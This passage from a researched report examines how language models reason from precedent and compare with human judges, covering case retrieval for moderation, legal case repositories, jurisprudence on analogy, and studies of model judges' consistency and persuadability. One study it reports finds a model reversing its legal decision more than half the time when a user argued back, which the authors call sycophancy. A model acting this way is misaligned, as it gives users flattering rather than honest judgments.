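| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Chen and Zhang suspect that decided cases helped less there because the moderators are lenient, even in doubtful situations.

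The gains are large, but the human results rest on only 10 comments from r/Coronavirus and 20 from r/Games. Comparing five groups also makes it more likely that at least one result is significant by chance. A strict correction for this would require a p-value below 0.01. Three of GPT-4-turbo's gains meet that threshold, but none of the human gains clearly does.

The written rules were also at a disadvantage in the toxicity task. Both groups of raters got the same list, even though Chen and Zhang had chosen the groups because their ratings tend to differ. A participant could learn what people who had been targets would call a 3 from fifteen of their past ratings, but not from any general list. So some of the gain probably came from information missing from the rules. This is still a practical argument for using cases, since many communities have norms that nobody has managed to write down.

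After marking the precedents, each human participant also gave a personal decision that did not have to follow them. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these personal decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from rules, so reading the precedents was not enough. Accuracy improved when the program counted the precedents participants had chosen and ignored their personal decisions. The pattern reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where personal decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions made from rules. Chen and Zhang could not run this comparison on GPT-4-turbo because the 15 cases would not all fit into one prompt. The model processed the past cases one at a time and never compared them with each other.

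"Binding" has an unusual meaning in this method. A participant could dismiss a precedent with a click, whereas a judge has to give reasons for distinguishing one. Three loosely related cases can also outvote a single precedent that is exactly on point, which a judge could follow on its own.

The study's findings on how many cases to retrieve are less clear. Chen and Zhang write in their abstract that retrieving more cases helped, but in the body of the paper they report no consistent relationship between the number retrieved and accuracy. Results for some groups levelled off at three or five cases, while r/Games was still improving at ten. Results were unstable when very few cases were retrieved, partly because those cases might not include one with the right outcome.

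### When the store contains mistakes

A wrong decision in the store counts as much as a right one. Yao and colleagues measured how much such errors change models' decisions. They stored 780 past cases and used a keyword search to choose three for each new refund or warranty request. When they reversed every recorded decision, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 25 percentage points towards the reversed decisions. It still moved 16 points when the store held no near-copies of the request. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no detectable shift.

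Those two stronger models had a different problem, because accurate records made their decisions worse. Three people read 40 of the requests, using only the written policy, and agreed on whether to approve or deny 39. Without past cases, Sol gave the same answer as these people 95 percent of the time. When the search added correctly decided past cases, Sol's agreement with them fell by 15 percentage points and Opus's by 20. The likely cause is the contrast effect described earlier, in which a request looks weaker beside a strong claim.

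This result is compatible with the Reddit results because past cases served different purposes in the two studies. Yao and colleagues told the models to apply a written policy, and the human judges used only that policy, so past cases could only distract the models. On Reddit, past decisions contained information about moderators' habits that was missing from the guidelines. Deciding when copying a style infringes copyright is much more like the Reddit task, since the statute contains nothing about style.

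### Building a repository in advance

Past decisions cover only the disputes that happened to arise. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed filling the gaps deliberately and worked through the process for an AI system that gives legal advice.

The researchers began with 33 seed cases, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The company has millions of American users, collects and sells their data, and runs advertisements.

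In August 2023, the researchers held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers from the United States and Britain. The experts considered five ways an AI system might respond: a warning that the question breaks its content policy, a refusal with advice to see a professional, a general answer, a specific answer that cites laws, and a follow-up question. They discussed which response would be appropriate and which facts would change their minds. For the game company, these facts included where it operated, whether any users were children, and whether its advertisers were also collecting data.

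GPT-4 then wrote variations on each seed case by changing one of these dimensions. In the variations on the game company's question, the advertisers either collect no data, collect data independently, or collect data and share it with the company. Members of the public would rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of response was, and correct any variations that made no sense. A finished entry consists of a case and a judgment about which responses suit it.

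Nobody had trained a model on the repository when Feng and colleagues described it, so the process is a proposal without a measured benefit.

The set of variations could also grow very large. If each of the 33 seed cases has five important dimensions with three settings each, changing one dimension at a time takes 33 × 5 × 3 = 495 variations, and covering every combination takes 33 × 3^5 = 8,019. People would have to rate five responses to each variation. The smaller set would miss any fact that matters only in combination with another. In a dispute over two pictures, a shared pose may matter little by itself but a great deal when the composition and lighting also match.

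Feng and colleagues regard a case as a weak precedent if the people judging it have no firm view or if it lacks important details. Leaving out cases with missing details makes sense. But if developers also discard cases because informed people hesitate over them, the repository will over-represent easy cases, whereas law reports over-represent hard ones. A model trained on it would learn that a ban on vehicles in the park covers a bus, but not whether it covers a toy car.

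### Agreement on outcomes, agreement on principles

The workshops rest on the assumption that people can usefully judge cases even when they disagree about the principles behind them. Feng and colleagues drew this assumption partly from Cass Sunstein, an American law professor. As Caputo explains, Sunstein calls this kind of judgment an incompletely theorised agreement. One person may think Steinberg deserved to win because artists own what their labour produces, and another because unpaid copying would discourage future magazine covers. Both can accept the result, and a narrow reason for it such as "the poster reused his buildings", without agreeing on what copyright is for.

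Sunstein treats these settled results as the fixed points of law. Lawyers reason from them by analogy and develop principles that go only a little beyond the cases at hand. This lets people with incompatible moral views live under the same law, and it would also suit a company whose model serves such people.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that cases have no clear meaning until someone interprets them using a principle. His ideal judge starts with several principles that might explain the past decisions and discards any that don't fit most of the important decisions. If more than one principle remains, the judge chooses the one that shows the community's legal record in its best moral light.

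Caputo illustrates the need for principles with head coverings. Some worshippers take theirs off to pray, while others believe piety requires one. The boy in Hart's example, who learned to bare his head by watching his father in church, would do the wrong thing on his first visit to a synagogue. More examples from the same church would only make him more confident. He needs to know that his father bared his head to show respect.

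However, Dworkin's method is only as reliable as the judge's grasp of the principle. Dworkin conceded that each judge would come to rely on a fairly individual conception of the law and would sometimes decide by instinct. Telling a model to put copyright law in its best light does little to help a developer predict the model's behaviour, unless the developer also knows what the model will count as best.

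### What makes two cases alike

Larry Alexander, another American legal philosopher, has objected for decades to the idea that lawyers can reason directly from one case to another. Any two disputes have countless similarities and differences. Steinberg and Yonay's heirs both sued Hollywood studios over films, and both suits involved work published in magazines, but those similarities don't explain why Steinberg won and the heirs lost. Anyone who says that a new poster is like the one in *Steinberg* must already have a standard under which shared lettering matters and the defendant's industry does not. For Alexander, that standard is a rule, and the rule decides the new case. Without a rule, he argues, a judge who claims to reason by analogy is making a new moral judgment.

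Sunstein accepted that analogy alone cannot show which similarities between cases are relevant. He replied that general theories are too inflexible to balance everything people want from law, and that convictions about particular cases deserve priority over such theories. In his view, a principle is justified by making sense of those convictions. Because people constantly draw analogies without training, he thought a legal system could start with judgments about cases and develop narrow principles as it made those judgments consistent.

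Sunstein supported this with *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the forced sterilisation of a woman in a state institution. Holmes used analogies, but Sunstein argued that the decision rested mainly on a very broad idea of public welfare, and that Holmes never tested this idea against narrower principles that would also have explained the earlier cases.

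The example is good evidence that broad principles can mislead judges, but it does not explain how a judge identifies the similarities that matter. Sunstein later conceded that some theory is necessary. In a paper about AI and analogy, he wrote that a reasoner has to ask which principle is better, and argued that the AI of the time could not do this. Caputo remarks that this sounds like Dworkin. It also makes the idea of agreement without theory harder to defend, because people who disagree about morality will often disagree about which principle is better.

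The same problem appears when a program has to measure similarity. Caputo suggests drawing on mathematical work on the subject, including an influential formula by the psychologist Amos Tversky. In a simple version, the similarity of two cases is the total weight of the factors they share minus the total weight of the factors only one of them has.

In the two picture precedents from earlier, the owner won precedent A, {p1, p2, d1}, and the copier won precedent B, {p3, d2, d3}. In a new dispute, {p1, d2}, the defendant copied the composition but changed many details. Neither precedent settles this dispute under the reason model. Which precedent is nearer depends entirely on the weights.

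| Weights | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Nearer precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every factor counts 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 3 = −2 | Tie |
| Composition (p1) counts 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | A, so the owner wins |
| Different details (d2) count 2 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | B, so the copier wins |

The weights serve as Alexander's rule. A developer could try to learn them from decided cases by searching for values that put disputes with the same outcome close together. This would partly answer Alexander, because the standard of relevance would come from the precedents. But A and B fit either set of weights, so the new dispute stays open until somebody decides it or a similar one.

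Retrieval by embedding also relies on weights, but they are hidden in a model that learned them from general text. Chen and Zhang used an off-the-shelf OpenAI embedding that was not designed to tell moderators' reasons apart. In legal disputes, such an embedding could easily favour cases with similar subject matter over cases that raise a similar legal point. If Donald MacPherson's lawyer had used one in 1916 to find cases like that of a Buick with a collapsed wheel, it might well have ranked the 1842 coachman's case above the 1852 case of the mislabelled poison, because a coach is more like a car than a bottle of poison is. But the coachman lost, and the poison case was much more useful to MacPherson.

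To that extent, embeddings illustrate Alexander's objection, because they provide a standard of likeness that nobody chose for its legal relevance and nobody can read.

In Chen and Zhang's method, though, the embedding only proposes candidates, and a person or language model then rejects those that don't apply. Alexander would ask what standard that person or model uses. GPT-4-turbo had very little guidance, since its instructions described a past decision as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one. Its accuracy still rose by more than 20 points in four groups, so the similarities it used must have been related to the moderators' decisions.

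Yao and colleagues also found that recorded decisions shifted DeepSeek's answers by about 40 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request. When they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the shift was 6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek evidently gave more weight to closer cases, but near-copies share both wording and relevant facts, so the result doesn't show which similarity mattered. A better test would use past cases that look alike but differ on the decisive fact, such as the coach and Buick cases.

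### Using rules and cases together

Caputo's criticism of case repositories follows from the problem of relevance. When experts choose the dimensions, they decide in advance which differences can matter, and people outside the workshop have no say. A model trained on the results may also extrapolate in ways nobody predicted. To make the pattern unmistakable, developers would need to add so many examples that they might as well try to write a rule for everything.

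In Caputo's alternative, members of the public first choose a general principle, such as fairness, and a language model writes situations to which it might apply. People then say whether each outcome matches what they meant, and why. If supporters of different principles reach the same verdict on a situation, the developer has found one of Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements and can treat it as a fixed point. Caputo takes from Dworkin the idea of higher-order principles for resolving conflicts, for example that majority opinion should usually prevail but yield when basic rights are at stake.

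For copyright, people might start from the principle that a model should respect artists while leaving their styles free for anyone to use. The language model would write fifty requests that test this principle, and people's answers would show what they thought "respect" required. Who should answer is a separate question, since members of the public may not know what the law allows.

This plan would give each principle more definite content, but it does not answer Alexander's objection. Caputo wants the relevant likenesses to emerge as a language model explores the possible cases, without experts to define them. The model would then choose the dimensions, and its choices would be harder to examine than those of 20 lawyers who explained theirs in a workshop. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, acknowledged the related weakness that models tend to produce typical examples, so they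 may not cover the unusual applications where a principle most needs clarifying. He also left open how much weight each decision should have as a precedent, and called for experiments.

People who teach a classifier tend to mix methods. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people without programming experience to build personal filters for YouTube comments. Each participant first labelled 100 comments about politics, and these labels served as the answer key. Participants then had up to 15 minutes with each of three tools. One learned from comments the participant labelled, one applied rules the participant wrote, and one passed the participant's written instructions to a language model.

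Instructions to the language model generally produced filters fastest, and produced the best ones, mainly because they caught more of the comments people wanted to remove. This is only weak evidence against cases, because the tool that learned from labels lacked a language model's background knowledge. Participants found labelling easiest when their preferences were intuitive but hard to define, and rules easiest when they wanted to block a particular topic or event. The style line seems closer to the first situation, since many people can recognise a copy but cannot say how much copying is too much.

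Instructions were quick to write but hard to improve, and their performance often stopped rising within five minutes. Participants who kept trying began to paste in comments the filter had misclassified, or to write instructions that looked like rules. Jin and colleagues' better-performing prompts similarly combined a short rule with a few cases to show what it meant.

Judicial opinions give both the facts and outcome of a case and the reasons for that outcome. Judge Stanton's opinion in *Steinberg* describes the pictures, states the result, and names the features that mattered, such as the lettering and the rearranged façades. Those reasons supply some of the standard of relevance that Alexander asks for. The case stores built by Chen and Zhang and by Yao and colleagues held only facts and outcomes, so their experiments do not show how much better a model would do if it could also read the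 reasons for each outcome.

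## How models decide disputes compared with human judges

Judges usually read briefs, evidence and full opinions rather than only a few facts and past outcomes. In two experiments, Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, gave a language model much the same file that US federal judges had used to decide a dispute. They asked whether the model would decide like a formalist, who relies only on legal materials such as statutes and precedents, or like a realist, whose decisions also respond to policy, fairness or sympathy for a party. Judges mostly describe their own work in formalist terms, but legal realists have argued since the early twentieth century that this description is often inaccurate.

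### A war-crimes appeal

The first experiment copies one that Spamann and Klöhn published in 2016. They asked 31 federal judges to decide an appeal adapted from a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. On appeal, he argued that aiding a crime requires help "specifically directed" at it.

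Some judges received a tribunal precedent that rejected this requirement, which supported affirming the conviction. The others received one that accepted it, which supported reversal. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant. In one version he deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and in the other he ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The researchers considered this difference legally irrelevant, although a judge could arguably have taken remorse as a sign of his intent.

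In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times in each of the four conditions. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. Spamann and Klöhn had also tested 91 law students. The table shows how often each group affirmed the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
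|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges affirmed the unsympathetic defendant's conviction much more often than the sympathetic one's. Precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. They affirmed more often when it supported reversal, but that difference is probably due to chance, since the percentages imply that no condition had more than about ten judges. GPT-4o and the students instead responded to precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

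Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist that applies precedent correctly. This looks generous, because GPT-4o still affirmed about three times in four when precedent supported reversal (lower half of the table). Its decision matched the precedent in 61 of the 100 runs, compared with about two thirds of the time for the students and 42 percent for the judges. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o is biased towards affirming, which is how most real appeals end. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so even a strict formalist could have declined to follow it.

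None of the three groups mentioned sympathy when explaining their decisions. The judges' written reasons therefore left out something that apparently affected the result. A model trained on judicial opinions learns the reasons judges give, which Posner and Saran call the "official story" of judging. It has much less chance to learn about influences that nobody wrote down.

### Trying to make the model judge differently

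Posner and Saran then tried to bring GPT-4o closer to the human judges by changing its instructions. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, GPT-4o acknowledged the defendant's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant. With this instruction, precedent also no longer had a measurable effect.

Posner and Saran next gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five judges would affirm the sympathetic officer's conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when told to adopt each judge's philosophy, it affirmed the conviction every time. When told to judge as a realist, it gave policy reasons for the result that the precedent already supported.

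GPT-4o's predictions about real judges were no more sensitive to sympathy than its own decisions. When asked how many of 25 judges would affirm, it answered 18 in three conditions and 17 in the fourth. Those answers are close to the human judges' overall rate of 74 percent, but they don't reflect how much sympathy changed the judges' decisions.

Posner and Saran repeated the original experiment with six more models. The gaps in the table are average differences in affirmance rates, in percentage points. The ranges cover different temperature settings, which control how random a model's choice of words is.

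| Model | Followed precedent | Favoured the sympathetic defendant | Gap from judges | Gap from students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 19–21 | 9–12 |
| o4-mini | Yes | No | 25–31 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | No | 51–54 | 28–31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | No (the reverse at the lower temperature) | 50 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | No | 58–60 | 33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Yes | Yes | 31–34 | 21–24 |
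| GPT-4.1 | Only at the higher temperature | Only at the higher temperature | 7–25 | 29–35 |

Every model except GPT-4.1 was closer to the students than to the judges. Gemini 3 Pro, however, was still 33 points from the students, compared with about 60 from the judges, so it did not decide much like either group. The last four models in the table read the complete documents, and two of them sometimes favoured the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o showed no such preference, perhaps partly because it read summaries instead, which could have left out the details that made him sympathetic.

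### A car accident under a rule and a standard

For their second study, Posner and Saran used a dispute closer to most judges' daily work than a war crimes appeal. It came from an experiment with 61 federal judges that Klerman and Spamann published in 2024. A woman is severely injured in a car accident while her friend is driving. A court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, but Kansas law, as the file describes it, caps such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

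In half of the conditions, the case is in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others, it is in South Dakota, where the standard is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Under this standard, the court considers where the injury and the careless driving took place, where the parties lived, and where their relationship was centred. Klerman and Spamann treated the state where both friends lived at the time of the accident as the correct answer because two South Dakota precedents had applied the law of the parties' shared home state.

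The accident always happened in either Wyoming or South Dakota while both friends lived in the other state, so the two states' laws called for opposite answers. The designers also made one friend more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-5 through each of the eight conditions 25 times, using the original materials word for word. The model gave the designated answer all 200 times.

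| Court | Accident in | Friends' home state | More sympathetic party | Designated answer | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Plaintiff | Kansas | 1 of 3 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Defendant | Kansas | 2 of 2 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Plaintiff | Nebraska | 4 of 4 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Defendant | Nebraska | 3 of 4 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Plaintiff | Nebraska | 7 of 13 |
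| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Defendant | Nebraska | 9 of 12 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Plaintiff | Kansas | 2 of 11 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Defendant | Kansas | 4 of 12 |

Of the 61 judges, 32 (52 percent) gave the designated answer. These included 10 of the 13 judges under the Wyoming rule and 22 of the 48 under the South Dakota standard, a difference that was not statistically significant.

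Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges this time, but many of them seem to have disliked the cap. The designated answer was reached by 23 of 33 judges when it gave the plaintiff full damages, but by only 9 of 28 when it imposed the cap. A judge who ignored the law and always chose Nebraska would have scored 54 percent, slightly better than the real judges. Posner and Saran consider aversion to the cap a plausible explanation, though the sample is too small to prove it.

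The researchers also checked whether GPT-5's perfect score depended on the prompt or on having seen the study before. It scored 100 percent again when they told it that it was in an experiment and that they had chosen the facts deliberately. It could not identify the study from the materials, and more than once wrongly attributed it to Cass Sunstein. The Kansas Supreme Court had struck down the real cap in 2019, but GPT-5 accepted the file's older account of the law.

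Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92, GPT-4o 90, o4-mini 79 and Llama 4 Maverick 75, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50. GPT-4.1 chose the friends' home state every time, which was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run.

GPT-4.1's result exposes a weakness in the design. Wyoming and South Dakota differ both in the form of their law, which is a rule in one and a standard in the other, and in which state's law they favour. A judge who simply prefers home-state law will therefore appear to follow standards better than rules. Separating these two effects would require a rule that favours the home state and a standard that favours the place of the accident.

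The South Dakota answer is also open to doubt, because Posner and Saran themselves are not sure that the standard permits only one result. The file included a Hawaii decision that applied Hawaii law to an accident there, although the couple came from New York. One judge chose Kansas because the car rental, the accident and the plaintiff's long hospital stay were all there. If South Dakota law allows that reasoning, the judges' 46 percent under the standard does not measure error.

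GPT-5's score therefore shows that it can find and follow settled doctrine in a long file where both sides have arguments. Judge Stanton had a harder job in *Steinberg* because no pair of precedents settled whether a poster with those buildings and that lettering infringed. He had to decide how much the similarities mattered.

### Whether the judges made mistakes

Posner and Saran are wary of calling the judges' departures errors. On the realist view, judges who soften a rule when it would cause an injustice help the law develop and maintain public confidence in it. A model that never does this could be a worse judge because it follows rules more strictly. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that law students had followed precedent more closely than judges, and asked whether anyone would want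 law students to be judges.

Many readers of the war-crimes study concluded instead that GPT-4o was the better judge. A formalist would say that Kansas legislators had already decided how much an injured passenger should recover, and that a judge who disagrees should still apply their decision. Formalists could also cite a 2018 study of bail in New York by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Posner and Saran discuss. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime. A statistical model with the same information could have cut jailing by 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Posner and Saran reply that few legal questions have a single measurable goal like this one.

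The judges' written explanations give the formalists some support. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from the designated answer, 14 compared where the friends lived at the time of the lawsuit, after the defendant had moved. Under the law, the relevant time was that of the accident. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers. This mistake does not develop the law, although dislike of the cap may have made judges more willing to accept it. The judges also had a 50-minute limit.

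Judges who want to develop the law also have to show their reasoning. When Cardozo extended the category of dangerous things to a car, he gave a reason that later courts could apply or limit. In the war-crimes appeal, no judge mentioned sympathy, so a later court would have had only a puzzling outcome to follow. Two Wyoming judges were more open. To avoid the Kansas cap, they invoked a public-policy exception that later courts could accept or reject.

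The comparison with students is also weaker evidence than Posner suggests. Students who apply a precedent well in a timed exercise may still lack the judgment to run a trial or to recognise when a precedent no longer serves its purpose.

### The same question twenty times

In 2007 the Virginia Supreme Court removed Judge James Shull from the bench for settling a child-custody question by tossing a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compare language models to Shull in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They took 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented and had OpenAI's o1 condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They told o1 to change the names and make the arguments equally strong.

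They then asked three models who should win, putting each question to each model 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature to zero, which should make a model's answers as repeatable as possible. A model counted as unstable on a question unless all 20 of its answers named the same winner.

| Model | Questions with unstable answers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
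| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% |

The definition is strict, because a model that gives its less common answer 5 percent of the time has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of giving it at least once in 20 tries. On many of their unstable questions, GPT-4o and Gemini rarely gave the less common answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also ran o1 on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14 of them, or 28 percent. It was probably more stable than GPT-4o, even though o1's temperature could not be set below 1.

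A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model reached opposite results, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In one case about commercial advertising, a restriction was lawful only if it was no more extensive than necessary. The models sometimes wrote that it met this test and sometimes that it did not, and gave respectable reasons either way. Someone who saw only one of those answers might have found it convincing.

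The war-crimes appeal produced similar variation. Posner and Saran later repeated their 100 GPT-4o runs with the same random seeds, numbers meant to make the output reproducible, and 24 decisions changed. In the car-accident case, by contrast, all 25 of GPT-5's runs in each condition reached the same result.

### Rewording the question

People seldom ask the same legal question in the same words, and a model's answer can depend on the wording. When the law professor Jonathan Choi put five legal questions to ChatGPT, rephrasing each one 2,000 times, the answers varied. Posner and Saran cite this work as a warning about model judges, and add that Choi found substantial disagreement between models. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that models' answers about the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts also shifted with the format of the question, and matched people's judgments only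 moderately at best.

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the sensitivity on general benchmarks to rigid scoring, which can reject a correct answer because the model phrased it unexpectedly. Random variation can also look like an effect of wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 model judges on tasks outside law and found them less consistent when a prompt was reworded than when the same prompt was repeated.

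Neither explanation does much to excuse the models' answers in the split appeals, because the wording there never changed and each model was asked plainly, in a follow-up question, which party should win.

### Better and worse advocates

In a real dispute, lawyers choose how to word each side's case, and each side wants a judge who is easy to persuade. A judge should be open to a good argument, but the result should not depend mainly on who could afford the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how far advocacy sways language models acting as judges. They used 15 appeals on which human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

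Four models of different ability (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Suttle and Lillis then gave 20 judge set-ups the facts of a case and one argument for each side, always from different advocates. They assigned the sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if advocacy did not affect the judge. Instead, the more successful advocate in a pair won about 58 to 70 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge.

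They ran two further tests. In the first, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the second, they asked the model for a decision without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite side only, sometimes also showing it its earlier answer. The table gives results for five of the judges.

| Model judge | Better advocate's win rate in the most uneven pairing | Winner changed when the order was swapped | Changed by a one-sided argument | Changed by the same argument with its earlier answer shown |
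|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 87% | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

Swapping the order changed GPT-5-nano's decision more often than not, and a one-sided argument nearly always persuaded it, even though it at first looks the hardest model to persuade. Suttle and Lillis infer that it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones, so an advocate gained little by arguing better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at the other extreme, changing its answer after a swap in 11 percent of trials. Those changes may be only ordinary instability, since it departed from its usual answer in 8 percent of runs even without arguments.

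Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom changed sides when it saw only the opposing argument, but it did so more than half the time when a user made the argument in reply to its decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. A court with two opposing advocates largely removes the problem, because there is no single user to agree with.

The better advocates may have deserved some of their success. Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin, so legal content made some difference. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100 of them. Both graduates and the model judges rated GPT-5.1 highest. The model judges also consistently rated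 GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. No human judges took the test, so it can't show whether they would have been harder to sway.

### Settled law and open questions

GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro appear in both the reassuring and the worrying studies. GPT-4o gave the designated answer in 90 percent of the car-accident runs but was unstable on 43 percent of the split appeals. Gemini 3 Pro gave the designated answer in every car-accident run, yet a better advocate could win two thirds of the split appeals when it was the judge. The obvious difference between the studies is the type of dispute. Under Wyoming's rule, any careful reader who knows where the accident happened will reach the same answer. Whether a restriction on advertising goes further than necessary depends on how a judge weighs competing interests, and a small change in emphasis can reverse the result.

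This is probably most of the explanation, but the studies also differed in other ways. The car-accident file contained full precedents and briefs, while the split appeals came as summaries of about a page. Models can also be inconsistent when a case has a determinate answer, as their mistakes on the artificial trade-secret cases showed.

A model can answer consistently even when the law is unsettled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer all 20 times on 89 percent of questions that had divided experienced judges. GPT-5 applied the friends' home-state law in all 100 South Dakota runs, although Posner and Saran doubt that the law required that choice. A developer who assumed that consistent answers meant a case was easy would miss many contested cases.

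Unstable answers are not a dependable sign of a contested case either, because different models were unstable on different questions. The three models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested were all unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, about twice as many as chance would produce. Asking a model directly may not help. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could tell ambiguous legal text from unambiguous text in eight Ninth Circuit cases, and the model disagreed with the court in four. That was a small test of an old model. Even GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest models in any of these experiments, are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may be more stable or better at identifying open questions.

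A more direct test would compare two versions of the same dispute, one that precedent settles and one that it leaves open. In the earlier example of two pictures, precedent A settles a dispute over a copied composition if the copier's only defence is a shared genre convention, but leaves it open if the pictures also differ in many details. A tester could give a model both versions many times, with strong and weak advocates on each side. The owner should win the settled version however well the copier's advocate argues. A model would have good reason to let the arguments change the result only in the open version.

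## Automated judgments of copying that is not word for word

In a test like that, the tester tells the model that the defendant copied the composition and that many details differ. In a real dispute, somebody has to find the similarities and differences by comparing the works. A developer who wants to check a chatbot's stories against published novels needs software to make the comparison, because nobody could read them all. In May 2026, US judges were still requiring copyright owners who complain about a model's output to make a plausible case of substantial similarity, as Whitford reported in *US judges stay true to ‘substantial similarity’ test* (2026).

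### What overlap measures count

The three short texts below are invented: an original, a retelling that copies its plot and main character, and an imitation that copies only its style.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | The lighthouse keeper was blind. He did not tell anyone. Each night he lit the lamp by its warmth. When his brother's ship came home, he put the lamp out. |
| Retelling | Nobody knew that old Tomas had lost his sight. He found the beacon's wick with his fingertips. The evening his only sibling sailed back, he left the rocks dark. |
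| Imitation | The baker was old. She did not like rain. Each night she counted the coins by the door. When the shutters came down, she put the kettle on. |

Nobody would sue over three or four sentences, but a novel that followed another novel's invented incidents this closely throughout might well infringe. A novel about a baker would not infringe just by being written in the same flat style.

Software usually measures copying by counting shared words or the changes that would turn one text into the other.

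| Compared with the original | Retelling | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word sequences in common | 0 | 3 |
| Longest series of words in the same order, allowing gaps | 5 words | 12 words |
| Edit distance (words to replace, add or delete) | 27 | 18 |

All three measures score the imitation as closer to the original than the retelling is. A different threshold would not help, because any threshold loose enough to flag the retelling would also flag the imitation.

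Embeddings would probably do better here, since both the original and the retelling are about a man who tends a light he cannot see. But embeddings can also overrate similarity when texts share a subject, as with the coach and the Buick, so a museum leaflet about blind lighthouse keepers might also score close to the original.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) write in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* that most tests of copying by language models measure literal overlap. They mention two exceptions, both from 2024. CopyBench is a benchmark that measures non-literal as well as literal reproduction. AIStorySimilarity compares plots, characters and themes, and its scores for plot and character had correlations of 0.72 to 0.85 with human ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Those ratings cover any similarity between two stories, including similarity in stock material.

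### PSALM's ten evaluators

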